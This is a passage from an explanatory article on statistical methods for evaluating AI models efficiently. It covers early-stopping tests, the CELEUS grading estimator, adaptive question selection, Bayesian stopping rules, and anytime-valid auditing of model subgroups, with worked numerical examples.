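Pilditch tested the safeguard on 2,000 simulated attempts with a success rate of 0.65 percent. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent, about four times the actual rate, because the prior still strongly influenced the estimate. With it, optstop continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8 percent. At a success rate of 0.65 percent, 120 independent attempts have a 46 percent chance of containing no successes, and 910 have a 0.3 percent chance.

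But this experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10 percent, and the default threshold is 1 percent. If optstop compares the same estimate with the default threshold, 2.7 percent would be too high to activate the safeguard, and the test would still stop after 120 attempts. Evaluators looking for rare abilities should probably raise the threshold or set a minimum number of attempts.

### Grading fewer answers

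*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reduces the number of answers that need grading, whereas Optstop reduces the number of model runs. The tested model first answers every question in a large pool, and a smaller model helps predict which answers are wrong. CELEUS then picks answers to grade, favoring those with the largest estimated prediction error.

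Picking suspicious answers would normally distort the measured error rate. CELEUS corrects for this with weights, as importance sampling does. Each time it grades an answer, it calculates

estimate = (known errors + predicted errors among the rest)/N + (actual − predicted)/(N × q)

N is the size of the pool, and q is the probability that CELEUS would pick this answer. "Actual" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and "predicted" is the smaller model's estimate of that value. The known errors are those found before this pick.

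Suppose the pool has 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong, and the smaller model correctly flags 200 of the wrong answers but misses the other 50. Before any grading, the first part of the formula is 0.20. If CELEUS picks an answer at random, it has a 5 percent chance of finding a missed error, and finding one adds 1 to the estimate, so the average estimate is 0.25. If it picks each missed error four times as often, it finds one 20 percent of the time, but each adds only a quarter as much. The average is still 0.25, and individual estimates vary much less.

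CELEUS uses these estimates to bet against every possible error rate. This produces a confidence sequence, so the evaluators can stop at any time. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same graded answers to group the questions and to calculate its interval. In a simulation that exposes the problem with this reuse, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true error rate 16.1 percent of the time, above the permitted 5 percent, while CELEUS's missed it 2.1 percent of the time.

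The table shows the median number of graded answers needed for an interval 5 points wide.

| Benchmark | Random picks, standard e-values | CELEUS without predictions or targeting | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie-review sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54 to 62 percent, but most of that comes from combining the graded answers more efficiently, which requires neither the smaller model nor the targeted picks. The baseline also needs a lot of answers. An ordinary 95 percent interval of the same width takes at most about 1,540 randomly chosen answers, less than half of what CELEUS needs on any of these benchmarks. In 1965, Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins proved that ordinary intervals remain approximately valid when the only reason for stopping is that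 they have reached a small target width. A team that follows this rule may not need CELEUS. Its guarantee is more useful to a team that might stop for other reasons, such as a worrying result.

CELEUS also has difficulty with small benchmarks. It reserves half its permitted error for the difference between the pool and the wider population of questions, and uses a cautious formula for it. With fewer than about 3,500 questions in the pool, this allowance alone is more than 5 points wide, so even grading every answer would not reach the target unless the error rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

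### Learning from earlier models' results

Most benchmarks come with a record of which questions earlier models answered correctly. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use that record to predict a new model's chance of answering each question correctly, and they update the predictions as the model's answers arrive.

Evaluators learn little from a question that the model will almost certainly answer correctly. One sensible rule is to pick questions in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of success, so that a question with a 50 percent chance comes up about five times as often as one with a 99 percent chance. Hsu and Shekhar use a more elaborate rule that favors questions expected to add the most evidence against both ends of the current confidence sequence. The interval remains valid even when the predictions are bad,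 though it can narrow more slowly.

The experiments used simulated models with 500 questions, and the paper gives no overall figure for the savings. No selection rule was best for all five kinds of model, but picking questions at random, combined with a simple betting test, was competitive for every kind.

Random selection does well partly because targeted selection limits the size of the bets. When evaluators rarely pick a question, its answer gets a large weight, so they must keep their bets small enough to avoid losing more than they have on one such answer. If the least likely question has a twentieth of the chance it would have under random selection, the largest safe stake on a bet that the model's accuracy is above 50 percent is about 14 times smaller. Evaluators should check that targeted selection beats random selection on their own benchmark before relying on it.

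### Does the stopping rule matter?

Pilditch justifies optstop partly with the stopping rule principle, accepted by many Bayesians, that the reason for stopping doesn't change the evidence the data provide. Suppose an agent solves nine tasks and fails three, and the null hypothesis is a success rate of 50 percent. One evaluator planned to run 12 tasks, and another planned to stop at the third failure. Their one-sided p-values are 0.073 and 0.033, which differ because the two plans allow different sets of possible results. A Bayesian who starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gets a 95.4 percent probability that the rate is above one half under either plan. The plan changes the probability of the data by the same factor for every possible rate, so it cancels out of the Bayesian calculation.

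Critics object that a rule can follow this principle and still raise many false alarms. In a simulation by John Kruschke, a rule based on Bayes factors rejected a true null hypothesis about 20 percent of the time. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis, averaged over the prior, divided by their probability under the null.

If the prior is right, Bayesian probabilities are correct on average no matter when the testers stop. Of all the claims they make with 95 percent probability, 95 percent will be true, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular true rate. A valid sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent whenever the null hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give the probability that an alarm is correct.

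Suppose only one update in 100 doubles a model's harmful-answer rate, and testers raise an alarm when the evidence favors harm by 20 to 1. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 20 and gets a 17 percent probability that the update did harm. The sequential test allows up to about five false alarms among the 99 harmless updates and at most one correct alarm, so about 17 percent of alarms are correct. The two calculations agree, and anyone deciding whether to withdraw the update needs the 17 percent figure.

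The approaches also agree about Bayes factors in an important case. If the null hypothesis is a single rate and the testers fix the prior beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the wealth of a bettor who spreads money over the possible rates according to that prior. It is therefore an e-process, and an alarm at 20 keeps the usual 5 percent limit. Kruschke's rule used the much lower threshold of 3 for rejecting the null and 1/3 for accepting it. The expected Bayes factor under the null is 1, so if A is the chance of a false rejection, then roughly

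3A + (1 − A)/3 = 1

which gives A = 25 percent. Overshooting the threshold lowers this somewhat. The 20 percent is thus a good argument against a threshold of 3, but a poor one against monitoring Bayes factors.

The disagreement is more serious when testers stop because a Bayesian interval excludes the null value. Under a smooth prior, such an interval behaves much like an ordinary confidence interval, so checking it repeatedly also adds false alarms. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, simulated a less extreme rule with a fair coin, counting 45 to 55 percent as fair and stopping when the 95 percent interval lay entirely inside or entirely outside that range. The rule wrongly classified the coin as unfair in about 6 percent of runs.

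Stopping when the interval was 8 points wide removed these errors but left 62 percent of runs without a verdict. An interval of that width takes about 600 flips, and it fits inside the 10-point range only if the observed rate is within 1 point of 50 percent. With a standard error of 2 points, that happens in 38 percent of runs. Kazin therefore requires both a narrow interval and a verdict before stopping. This left 2 percent of runs undecided, produced no false positives, and made the median run 5 percent longer.

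For a safety test with a fixed limit, a rule with a known error rate at that limit seems better than a Bayesian estimate, because a developer and a regulator may never agree on a prior. Bayesian estimates are more useful for deciding where to make the next attempt.

### An auditor who follows suspicions

People looking for faults in a model usually choose their cases as they go. They try a few, notice something odd and try more of the same kind. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to draw valid conclusions from such a search. Its null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of cases, such as 5 percent.

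Testing only the overall average can easily miss a violation in a subgroup. Suppose an auditor requires a model to be right at least 85 percent of the time in every large subgroup. A model that is right 40 percent of the time on a subgroup containing 5 percent of cases, and 95 percent of the time on the rest, violates this requirement even though its average is about 92 percent.

The auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the model will answer incorrectly. If the null hypothesis is true, the model has at least an 85 percent chance of answering correctly in every subgroup, so the bets can't be profitable on average and e-values remain valid, however the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next subgroup. This guarantee fails if the auditor handpicks the hardest case in a subgroup, because the model may be less accurate on that case than on the subgroup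 as a whole.

If the auditor bets as if accuracy were 50 percent, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. The bet is fair when accuracy is exactly 85 percent.

The auditor starts with two questions each in biology, physics and chemistry. The model gets the first four right and both chemistry questions wrong, which leaves the wealth at 1.3. The auditor asks four more chemistry questions:

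| Question | Answer | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Wrong | 4.4 |
| 8 | Right | 2.6 |
| 9 | Wrong | 8.7 |
| 10 | Wrong | 29 |

The wealth has passed 20, so after ten questions the auditor can reject the claim that every large subgroup meets the limit. The risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, even though the auditor switched to chemistry because of the early results and had no planned sample size.

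So few questions are enough only because the weakness is large. The next table gives the average number of questions needed from the weak subgroup, assuming the bet is sized for the subgroup's true accuracy and ignoring the overshoot.

| Accuracy in the weak subgroup | Points below the limit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45 | 6 |
| 60% | 25 | 16 |
| 70% | 15 | 42 |
| 80% | 5 | 330 |

Finding the subgroup takes additional observations. Zhou and colleagues simulated a model with a fault in chemistry and found that an audit could need as few as 15 to 25 observations, but only if the auditor knew from the start where the fault was. Their automated auditor retrained small neural networks after every answer to predict where the model would fail, and it usually needed more observations. The most powerful test kept starting new bets, as an e-detector does.

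They also tried the method on a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall but only 58 percent in its worst category. The auditor was not given the accuracy for each category, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

### What passing such an audit means

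An auditor who finds nothing may simply be bad at searching. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a separate hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within a set number of questions. After that many questions, the auditor also bets on right answers, and if the wealth from these bets reaches 20, the model passes the audit.

Formally, a pass shows only that at least one subgroup the auditor chose late in the search met the minimum accuracy. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies a sound model only in the limit of a very long search, and only if the auditor is certain to find any failing subgroup eventually. A company that publishes a pass should also report how often the same auditor finds deliberately planted faults.

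A failed audit has limits too, because it doesn't show how often users get wrong answers. In the chemistry example, half the answers were wrong, but the auditor went looking for wrong answers. CELEUS can recover an average from targeted picks because it records the probability of each one, which a person following a suspicion usually can't do. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of drawing them from real use, even the size of the weak subgroup is uncertain. Estimating how many users are affected requires a separate random sample of real requests.

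### Averages after an early stop

Even with randomly chosen cases, early stopping can bias the reported rate. In the earlier bet that a harmful-answer rate has risen from 1 to 2 percent, the fastest alarms come from runs with unusually many harmful answers at the start. An alarm after five harmful answers in 51 gives an observed rate of 9.8 percent, and any alarm within the first 200 answers gives a rate of at least 3.6 percent. An alarm after 2,250 answers gives a rate of about 1.6 percent. The alarms are valid, but a company that published the rate from an early alarm would greatly overstate how often the model gives harmful answers.

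Stopping at a target precision causes a much smaller bias. For a rate below 50 percent, the interval is narrower when a run has few successes by chance, so those runs stop sooner and the average estimate is slightly too low. The bias is approximately −(1 − 2p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the average number of observations. At a true rate of 5 percent and a target width of 5 percentage points, the average estimate is about a quarter of a percentage point too low.

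Choosing which questions to ask can distort an estimate more than choosing when to stop. When *CELEUS* left out the weights that correct for its targeted choice of questions, its estimates were off by about 1 point on two benchmarks and 2 points on the third, and the error persisted as more answers came in. With the weights, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size fixed in advance, but not necessarily at the point where evaluators decide to stop. Evaluators should therefore report the confidence sequence along with the average.
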